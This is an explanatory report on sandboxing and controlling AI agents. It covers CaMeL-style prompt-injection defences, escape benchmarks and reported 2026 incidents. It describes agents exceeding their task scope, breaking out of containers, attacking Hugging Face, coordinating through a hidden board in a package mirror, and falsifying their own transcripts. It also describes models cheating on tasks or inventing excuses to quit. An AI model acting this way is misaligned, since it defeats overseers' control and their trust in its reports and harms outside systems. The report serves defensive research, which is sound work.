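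A command can also hide its content even when nothing changes. Approval to run a file means little unless the reviewer knows what the file contains. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge the contents of any script the agent has written, and to treat a chain of joined commands as one action. The classifier can judge these scripts because the actions it receives include what the agent wrote. It does not receive the contents of scripts that came with a downloaded project, and Anthropic's rules instead treat running code from outside repositories as something to block.

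The strongest remedy is to check a copy of the code and run that same copy. The harness can store the command and every file it will execute where the agent can't change them, have the reviewer examine them there, and then run the program from that location. This doesn't work for a program that downloads more code after it starts, because the reviewed copy doesn't include that code. The operator has to block such downloads or accept that the new code will run unreviewed.

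Permissions can go out of date too. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends. Otherwise, an approval to edit a database during a repair might still be valid hours later, when the agent is doing something else.

### Removing the choice

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They work through the example of an assistant that finds all the tax documents on a computer and moves them into one folder.

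An assistant with a general shell can do the job, but text planted in a malicious document might cause it to run almost any command. At the other extreme, the designer can offer only a few fixed commands and never show the model any file contents. The planted text then has no effect, but the assistant can't recognise a tax document with an uninformative filename.

A compromise is to have the assistant commit to a set of commands before it opens any files. The assistant can still leak data while keeping to those commands. Finding files and moving files each look harmless, but together they are enough to locate private documents and move them to a public network drive.

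They prefer to send each document to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. Ordinary software then moves the files marked yes. A malicious document can contain false claims about itself and end up in the wrong folder, but it can't affect any other file, because a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction.

Narrow typed tools apply the same idea to actions. A typed tool accepts only certain kinds of value, such as a date or the name of an existing customer. If the PocketOS agent could have acted on its hosting provider only through a tool that repaired credentials in the staging environment, it could not have told the provider to delete the production database. But the operator would have had to foresee which repairs the agent might need to make.

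### One request through CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to keep more of an agent's flexibility. One model plans and another reads untrusted material, with ordinary software between them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with an example in which a user wants to message Bob, whose email address is somewhere in a team's chat channel.

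The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Without seeing the channel, it writes a small program, which in simplified form is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract_email(messages, "Bob")
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the messages and labels them with their source and who may read them. For the second line, it calls the reading model, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter stores the address with the same labels as the messages, so the address still counts as coming from the channel. Before the third line, it applies a security policy, a short piece of code that checks the tool, the values and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

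Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel asking any AI that reads it to send out the company's salary file. Even if the reading model treats this as a legitimate instruction, it can only return an address, and the program has no step that opens a salary file.

A second attacker posts a false address for Bob. The reading model may return it, and the program will then send a genuine message to the wrong person. The policy can prevent this by blocking any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. But Bob's real address came from the same source, so the policy also blocks the legitimate request. The user can get around this by typing the address into the request, but then the user is doing work the assistant was supposed to do.

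### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give a precise definition. CaMeL provides control-flow integrity, which means that trusted information alone fixes the possible sequences of tool calls. If u is the user's instruction and d the trusted descriptions of the tools, the plan is

P = f(u, d)

and untrusted data x does not appear in the formula. It may determine which of the branches already in P the program takes, but it can't add a branch. If the operator also sets policies, every tool call must satisfy them.

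The guarantee does not cover whether P is a good plan. CaMeL treats the user's request and the planning model as trusted, so the planner can write a program that cheats on a test. A plan fixed in advance might have helped at PocketOS, where the agent seems to have decided on the deletion only after it hit a credential problem. It would do less against a model that intended from the start to attack its surroundings, unless the tools or policies blocked the attack. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL can leak secrets indirectly, for example through the number of times a program repeats a visible step.

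Branches can also be dangerous in themselves. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. Their plans include routine steps such as closing a cookie notice. In a test, an agent following its plan exactly clicked on a fake notice inside an advertisement and went to a site of the attacker's choosing. Two extra defences, which compared the screenshot with the page's code or asked another model for a second opinion, did not reliably stop attacks of this kind.

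*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an even broader vulnerability. An agent's task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Although every branch was in the plan, whoever controlled the file could choose any tool and so use the plan as a general command line.

The guarantee also fails when agents delegate work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the database agent and the coordinator as data. The coordinator then pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request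 from its user. The notification agent sent the colleague her summary and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

They also prove that this problem arises for any agent that can read an untrusted source and call a second agent. Some request will make the first agent read the source and put what it finds into its instruction to the second, whose plan then depends on untrusted data. If the reading agent is the subordinate one, it can return the text to its superior, which can send it back as a new instruction. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to accept such requests.

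The solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool out of the instruction channel. The tests covered five models, with 949 planted attacks for each model and setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with the separate channels. No attack succeeded against one of the models, GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL, so this benchmark is of little use for judging how much the newest models need the protection. The proof matters more than the 0.2%, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it.

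### What the guarantee costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, chat and travel tasks and attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's original completion rate as 67%. Later tests mostly found lower rates. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the tasks without attacks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49. These tests used different models and adaptations, so they don't show a decline over time.

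*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) isolates the policies' effect on task completion by running the same models with and without them. On AgentDojo's 21 chat tasks, four recent models completed between four and six with policies and between 13 and 17 without them. But the policies are needed to stop attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on, while with policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

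Better planners recover part of the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks. It lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. A planner has to write code for data it hasn't seen, and stronger models do this better. Stronger models help less with the policies, because a rule against addresses from a chat channel blocks Bob's real address however good the plan is.

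Nikolaou and colleagues instead reduce the work wasted when a policy stops a program halfway through. Their system converts the plan into a map of every path it could take and checks the map before calling any tool. If it finds a forbidden path, it sends the planner an example and requests a new plan. It can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test, it caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The system can check only what is known from the plan in advance, so rules about who can currently read a file must still be checked when the program runs.

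| Method | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Nothing covered by the prompt runs without a yes | The person approves a harmful command |
| Forbidden commands | Text matching the list does not run | Different wording has the same effect |
| Allowed commands | Only listed commands start | A listed command runs harmful code |
| Probe on incoming text | Nothing; it adds a warning | The agent follows the planted text anyway |
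| Second-model review | A refused action does not run as submitted | The reviewer misjudges an action or never receives it |
| Narrow typed tools | The agent can request only the actions offered | The agent misuses one of those actions |
| CaMeL without policies | Untrusted data cannot add steps to one agent's plan | False data changes a value or selects a bad branch |
| CaMeL with policies | The same, and every tool call obeys the policies | The policies have gaps, or block honest work |

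The entries assume that the surrounding software works and that what runs is what the harness checked.

### Why a test of general skill needs a general shell

Restriction gives a firmer guarantee than checking because it doesn't depend on a model recognising danger each time. But it rules out actions in advance, and capability tests are often meant to show what a model will do when nobody has chosen its steps. A cybersecurity test that offered only approved actions would measure how well the model chooses among actions the operator had already thought of.

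On ordinary desktop tasks, Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, which uses a fixed plan, kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, but only about 28% with one attempt. An operator who used such a harness to decide whether a model was dangerous could badly underestimate what the model can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

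A harness can apply different rules in different places, giving the model an unrestricted shell inside a sealed sandbox but only narrow tools for anything that crosses the boundary. One tool might install software, accepting only a package name and version from a fixed list, while another accepts the finished answer. The model can still try different approaches inside the sandbox, and the operator has only a few kinds of request to check.

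OpenAI's package mirror shows why those requests need to be narrow. OpenAI ran its July tests without auto-review, and it maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. But auto-review examines only actions that need permission to cross the boundary. A direct attempt to reach the internet might have triggered it, but the agents already had permission to use the mirror. If the mirror had accepted only a package name and version, the agents would have had no folders to leave notes in and far fewer functions to attack.

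## The view that containment fails unless the model is willing to stay inside

A narrower package mirror would have closed the routes that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, but Ajeya Cotra expects such agents to find others. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and was one of three outside researchers who studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices. In Axios' September article *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Cotra argued that operators can harden their sandboxes, but in six months the agents will be much more capable and, if they have the same motives, will "try their hardest to find holes in your security".

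Describing a model as having motives doesn't require a view on whether it feels anything. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that it makes sense to describe a system as having goals if doing so helps predict what it will do. In this sense, an agent has a motive to leave its sandbox if it keeps looking for exits whenever its task goes badly, and experiments can measure how often that happens.

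Cotra still wants good sandboxes, but claims they will eventually fail unless the models inside them change too. OpenAI and Anthropic make milder claims. OpenAI warns against trusting any single control, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense", adding that Claude should behave appropriately when the other layers fail. Yet Anthropic also believes its own incidents would not have occurred if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended, so by its account containment alone would have been enough in those cases.

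A commenter on Cotra's essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) asked why OpenAI didn't use a machine with no outside connection. That would work for any test that needs nothing from outside, so Cotra's argument matters most where some connection has to stay open.

### The confinement problem

The difficulty is older than AI agents. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers how a customer who gives private data to a program written by someone else can stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

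Blocking a program's files and messages isn't enough to stop it from leaking data. The program might hide the data in the bill it produces, which it is allowed to send. It might also alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, so that another program on the same machine can read the changes in speed as a code. Lampson called this second kind of channel covert, because nobody designed it to carry information.

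Total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program, is usually impractical. Lampson therefore allowed a confined program to call an untrusted one only if that program is confined too. OpenAI broke this rule by letting its sandboxes call the package mirror, which was neither confined nor secure enough to trust.

Lampson's rules assume that the program may be hostile, so they don't depend on its willingness to obey them. They set out how much containment has to block, but don't establish whether anyone can block all of it.

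A later result appears to settle that question. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof borrows from Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish:

1. Suppose there is a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running them will cause harm.
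2. Take any harmless program T with an input I. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T finishes, and causes none if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes. This works for any T and I.
5. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

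The proof rules out a checker that is always right, but an operator can manage with one that errs only by rejecting harmless programs. For example, a checker could reject every program containing a loop without a fixed limit. This would block the trick program in step 2, but it would also block many harmless programs and make the harness less useful. A time limit also makes the question finite, though often still very hard. If a harness stops every run after 30 seconds, the checker only has to determine what happens in those 30 seconds.

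Isolation makes the prediction unnecessary. An operator can run the trick program in a sealed microVM without knowing whether it will reach its harmful step, because there is nothing of value there for that step to damage. This works only if the program can't escape the microVM, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The proof also doesn't depend on intelligence or motive. It applies as much to a student's ten-line program as to a superintelligence, so it can't show that containment gets harder as models improve, and Cotra's case has to rest on how agents behave. The same reasoning also rules out a perfect test of whether a program will always behave well, which is awkward for those who would rely on a model's good character.

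### Tasks with no permitted solution

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task names a program and a flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the benchmark, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they had improvised in the package mirror. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

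(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw. Some of those tasks are presumably still solvable, with a correct answer on record because a model reached it another way.

The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions told them to use only the named flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

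Within about four hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task and confirmed that the method worked. They kept going for days because they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer, although Cotra had expected to find that they broke in to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Storing the answers on a separate machine is good practice, but it would not have removed this reason for breaking out.

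Difficulty wasn't the only cause. OpenAI reports that its agents rarely gave up on any task and were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. It had given some of them far larger budgets than its products offer, to measure the most the models could do. Hard tasks also take longer, so the figures can't separate the effect of an impossible task from that of a long run.

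They can't rule out the subject matter either, since an agent told to hack one program may be readier to hack another. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the investigators found no particular evidence for this, and pointed to a biology task from May that depended on a missing protein file. An agent on that task left a note in the mirror asking others to upload the file. The next day another agent, needing the same file, searched Hugging Face with somebody else's exposed access token. Researchers would have to run the July model on several kinds of impossible tasks to settle this. OpenAI has locked that model away, which Cotra considers a loss to science.

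Training had probably strengthened the habit. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time behind the scenes, and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the July model.

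### What instructions can change

Motive depends on instructions as well as training, so an operator who uses someone else's model can still influence it. The same model can behave very differently under different instructions.

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. Research models normally take the benchmark with a short, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task). When OpenAI switched to the harness and system prompt from its public product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds, attacks could fall to less than 1% of their former rate. The result is preliminary, and because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, an operator can't tell whether copying the prompt alone would help.

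About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would still have left about seven. They would have had far less help from one another, but a single agent can be enough to find a way out.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that an instruction to stay within scope works less well once the model has taken further turns. Its researchers took transcripts from the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during tests, cut them off shortly before a harmful action, changed some of the text and let the model continue. Without any reminder of the task's scope, Claude Mythos 5 never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had received was a message limiting it to the systems named in its task, 55% of the time when it had taken one turn since that message, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the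 same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule at the top of a prompt may therefore have little effect by the thousandth action.

The wording has to address what the model's behaviour depends on, which in this case was whether the attack was authorised. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the rate at which the model engaged the company's system fell only from 69% to 67%. A banner on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining engagement was reading, not tampering. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

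Giving a model a permitted way to stop can also work. An internal Anthropic research model had lost access to its assigned target because the machine shut down automatically. Anthropic replayed this moment with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model ended the task within four turns every time. When Anthropic restarted the run from a later point, after the model had begun debating whether the internet around it was real, the model stopped within ten turns only 40% of the time.

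A model also needs a working way to quit a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit a task it had accidentally made impossible, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times and eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

### Biased reasoning and recklessness

A model may accept a rule against harming real systems and still reason its way around it. Across its incidents, Anthropic found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

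The clearest example is Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on the real internet while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said this of 1% of its actions.

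Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

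A model that is willing to stay inside the test environment must also judge correctly where that environment ends. Anthropic suspects that its training made this judgment harder. Many training exercises are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards concluding that it is in another one.

Training can also help. Anthropic has exercises in which the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only for accepting this. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early such exercises and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a larger set of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from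 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released model scored about 4.1.

### How much models differ

To find out whether these were isolated lapses, Anthropic simulated the situations and ran eight models through them. One simulation was a misconfigured hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of simulations gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking their sandbox.

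| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action (hacking exercise) | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape (ordinary work) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Cotra's warning applies if the model's motives stay the same, but here they changed. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary work, while most of the older models tried in around half of their runs. This improvement didn't fully carry over to the hacking exercise, where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than several older models.

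The percentages don't predict how often such behaviour would occur in real use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Anthropic still finds this worrying, because a model that treats a simulation as permission to do harm may one day mistake the real world for one.

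A third scenario gives the best evidence that training can create the motive. Anthropic imitated parts of the Hugging Face attack, using flaws that were easy to exploit so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of the eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to seek rewards by cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

### Giving an agent less reason to leave

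These results suggest that an operator can reduce escape attempts by changing the test. Every task should have a solution that works in the sandbox the agent will use. The operator can run a known solution there before the test and remove any task whose solution fails. This also catches missing files and broken tools. Keeping only tasks that some model has already passed is a poor substitute for this check, because a capability test needs problems that are still too hard for today's models. ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks may include some of these problems.

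The scope should list the systems an agent may touch and make clear that everything else is off limits, even if the agent can reach it. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents did this. Since reminders lose their effect within a few turns, the harness could attach the scope to every result it returns. This would take a little extra computation, and the operator should check that it doesn't lower scores on ordinary tasks.

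The agent also needs a way to stop that doesn't count against it. Suppose a test awards 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for giving up. On an impossible task, a cheat with any chance p of working has an expected score of p, so it always beats stopping. The LessWrong post *OpenAI trained its models for months …* describes such a model as having nothing to lose, and suggests that even a small penalty could change the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points and stopping costs nothing, cheating has an expected score of

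p − (1 − p)c

which is negative whenever p is less than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of a tenth of a point, a cheat would need a better than 9% chance of success to be worth trying.

This assumes that the agent weighs its chances in roughly this way. A penalty would also discourage honest attempts at hard but solvable tasks when success seemed unlikely, though a capability test is supposed to encourage them, and it would do little to deter a cheat that seemed likely to work. Penalties are more dangerous in training. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that laboratories should remove exercises that reward cheating instead of adding penalties elsewhere to balance them, because a model subject to both has a reason to avoid being caught. Cotra also attributes much of the desperation behind the July attack to punishment for failing impossible tasks.

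A model can also abuse an easy way to give up. When Anthropic looked for mild forms of biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, it found that the model had invented an excuse to give up in 18.6% of the flagged episodes. If a harness accepts every claim that a task is impossible, its results will understate what the model can do. The operator can require the model to give a reason, as Anthropic did in its replay, and count how often it gives up on tasks with known solutions.

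### Why good intentions don't replace walls

Nobody can yet verify a model's intentions well enough to rely on them. Anthropic audited its models before release and found no sign of misbehaviour this severe. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. What a model says can also depend on who it thinks will read it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary follow-up questions and in 27% when told that operators would not read the reply. Anthropic also tried to read the model's internal state directly, but found only weak evidence.

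A spotless record is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems. A model that misbehaves in 2% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing 150 independent runs with nothing wrong. At that rate, hundreds of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in July would misbehave. A model with good intentions can also make a mistake, such as installing a misspelt package.

Walls and willingness reduce different parts of the same risk. If N agents run, each has a chance a of trying to escape and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding, the expected number of escapes is

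N × a × s

With 20,000 agents, a = 1% and s = 0.1%, the expected number of escapes is 0.2. Cotra forecasts that s will rise as models improve. If it rises tenfold, the operator can expect two escapes, unless better training and test design also make attempts ten times rarer. The formula underestimates the number of escapes when agents can share what they learn, as they did in July, because one success then raises every other agent's chances.

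Cotra is right that hardening alone is a poor long-term plan for agents that keep trying to get out, but that doesn't mean containment fails without a willing model. An operator can check whether a sandbox currently has a route to the internet without knowing anything about the model's motives, and a test that needs no live connection can run in a sandbox without one. The model's willingness to stay inside matters more as the sandbox gains connections.

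### Whether some tests should wait

If neither the containment nor the model can be trusted yet, an operator could spare outsiders the risk by declining to run the most dangerous tests. OpenAI accepted some of this reasoning after July. It blocked ExploitGym from running and did not automatically bring back even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

The Dwarkesh Podcast interview describes considerable pressure after the incident to stop testing models' hacking skills. Cotra opposes a general halt, arguing that it would leave the problem in place and make it harder to see. A halt also would not have applied to the tasks that gave the early warnings, because the OpenAI agents that first misused the mirror in May were working on a spreadsheet and a protein problem, not on hacking.

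A delay tied to particular conditions is easier to defend. An operator could delay a test until its tasks have known solutions, its exit command works and someone has checked from inside the sandbox that no route leads out. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. An operator who can't meet such conditions can still run the same test with the product's safeguards on, though the measurement will be less complete.

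## Whether sandboxes hold against capable models

An operator who checks from inside a sandbox that no route leads out can test only the routes somebody thought to try, and a capable model may think of others. McKerchar still expects ordinary security fundamentals to decide the outcome, while Cotra expects agents to keep finding holes. Researchers can settle part of this dispute by putting strong models in sandboxes, asking them to get out, and counting how many do.

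### Escapes from flawed containers

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) describe SandboxEscapeBench, AISI's escape test, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. The test puts one sandbox inside another so that a model can escape the inner one without reaching real infrastructure. The model works in a container, which runs inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses. The team hides a secret string in the virtual machine's files, where nothing in the container should be able to read it. A model that returns the string has escaped the container.

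The team planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Eight tasks involve the software that starts and runs containers, or careless settings such as elevated privileges. Six involve flaws in the Linux kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, for example through exposed secrets. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced security professional would need. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 would take less than half an hour.

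The model gets a command line and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. The team tells it that it has to escape, but not which weakness they planted. In the original tests, each model made five attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

GPT-5 escaped the sandbox in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. The rate was 18% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did well on the easy tasks, succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and never solved a task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so it is inexpensive to run an agent again if its first attempt fails.

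GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 but escaped in only 27% of its runs. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. The model may also have been less willing to try, since it stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed runs and often wrote refusals partway through. A low score on an escape test therefore doesn't prove that a model can't escape.

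The team soon had to update the results. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It failed in 14 runs, a success rate of about 84% if it made the usual 90 attempts. In all 14, the sandbox crashed while the model was trying to exploit it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed 30 to 32 times, and crashes accounted for about half to two-thirds of those failures.

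Greater skill may not explain the whole improvement, because the newer models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. In the original tests, each tenfold increase in the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An operator who tests a sandbox only with short runs may therefore miss an escape that a model would find in a longer run.

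Marchand and colleagues count the crashes as failed escapes because a crash stops the agent and would attract attention in a real system. But some attacks on the kernel made the whole virtual machine unresponsive, so if a harness runs many containers on one machine, one agent's failed escape can interrupt all the others.

### What planted flaws can show

The team knew every container had a way out, so the scores don't measure how likely a model is to escape from a patched and well-configured one. They do show that an operator can't count on a capable agent to overlook a mistake. Such mistakes occur in real tests. Marchand and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation from 2024 in which the model o1 found an exposed control interface for Docker, a container system, and used it to start containers and read protected files.

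During the benchmark's development, models also found four ways out of the sandbox that the team hadn't planned. Two used default login credentials on the virtual machine, and another used a kernel flaw that the team had left in place while preparing a different one. Ordinary operators will probably leave such openings too, since even specialists building an escape test did.

A patched container is harder for an agent to escape because the agent has to find an undocumented flaw. Marchand and colleagues measured a small part of this difficulty by telling two models which weakness they faced. Opus 4.5 then solved roughly twice as many of the hard tasks. GPT-5 worked faster at first, but with the full budget it did little better than it had without the hint. Neither result shows how often a model would find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about when someone first exploits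 it.

The benchmark also does not test escapes from virtual machines, and its design depends on the outer virtual machine remaining secure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends virtual-machine isolation as a minimum, with a container inside to remove unnecessary privileges. AISI used the same arrangement to protect its own infrastructure.

Anthropic ran a more open-ended test for the system card (safety report) released with Mythos Preview in April 2026, asking the model to break out of a sandbox. The model succeeded, emailed a researcher and then published its exploit online, according to the press release *An AI Escaped Its Sandbox* (2026). Because Anthropic requested the escape, the test is evidence of the model's ability but provides little evidence about whether it would have tried on its own. Publishing the exploit carries a separate risk, since anyone who found it could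 have used it against a similar system.

### Escapes from virtual machines

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) challenges security engineers' long-held view that a virtual machine is strong enough for almost any untrusted program. The security company points out that a useful virtual machine shares software and resources with its host. People want to see its screen and move files in and out, and they usually give it some network access. An agent can attack each of these connections.

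In the company's test, a preview of GPT 5.6-Cyber had the sole task of escaping from a virtual machine built with QEMU and KVM. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and QEMU emulates their devices. The model escaped three times, according to Security Arsenal's *AI Agents Are Breaking Out of QEMU/KVM VMs* (2026). It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After the researcher fully patched the host, the model used flaws that were public but whose fixes had not all reached the packaged software.

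Security Arsenal describes the host as fully patched for all three escapes, but by its own account the researcher fully patched it only after the first escape. The second escape is more worrying, because an operator who promptly installed every available update would still have been exposed. Developers often publish a fix before Linux distributions package it, and an agent that reads the fix can learn where the flaw is.

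A harness could avoid some of this risk with a microVM such as Firecracker, which leaves out most of QEMU's devices and has no screen to share. But the model's first escape relied on flaws in the host's kernel, which Firecracker also uses, so having fewer devices might not have stopped it. The test also covered only an agent told to escape. The test suggests that patched virtual machines are much weaker than SandboxEscapeBench could show, though three escapes aren't enough to estimate a success rate for other models or configurations.

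### From OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, nobody asked for an escape or planted a flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. Each run had its own container, which sat inside a virtual machine and had no direct internet access. Agents could install software only through a package mirror, a copy of the product Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own systems.

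OpenAI had just rebuilt the mirror after the early July outage and blocked the flaws it knew about. The first agents that Wijk and colleagues studied started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Roughly three hours later, an agent made the new mirror fetch a public bug-tracking page from the internet. OpenAI's firewall still blocked direct traffic, but agents could now send requests through the mirror.

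The agents also rebuilt their message board, this time in folder names in the mirror's cache. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results helped the others.

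On July 9, two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained administrator rights on the virtual machines underneath. When the firewall blocked one of the agents, that agent exploited a zero-day vulnerability in the mirror.

Leaving the container also let agents falsify parts of their own record. They replaced some of the software that ran their commands, so that a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. OpenAI said that no tampering it observed had changed its logs, but that is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave them. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones.

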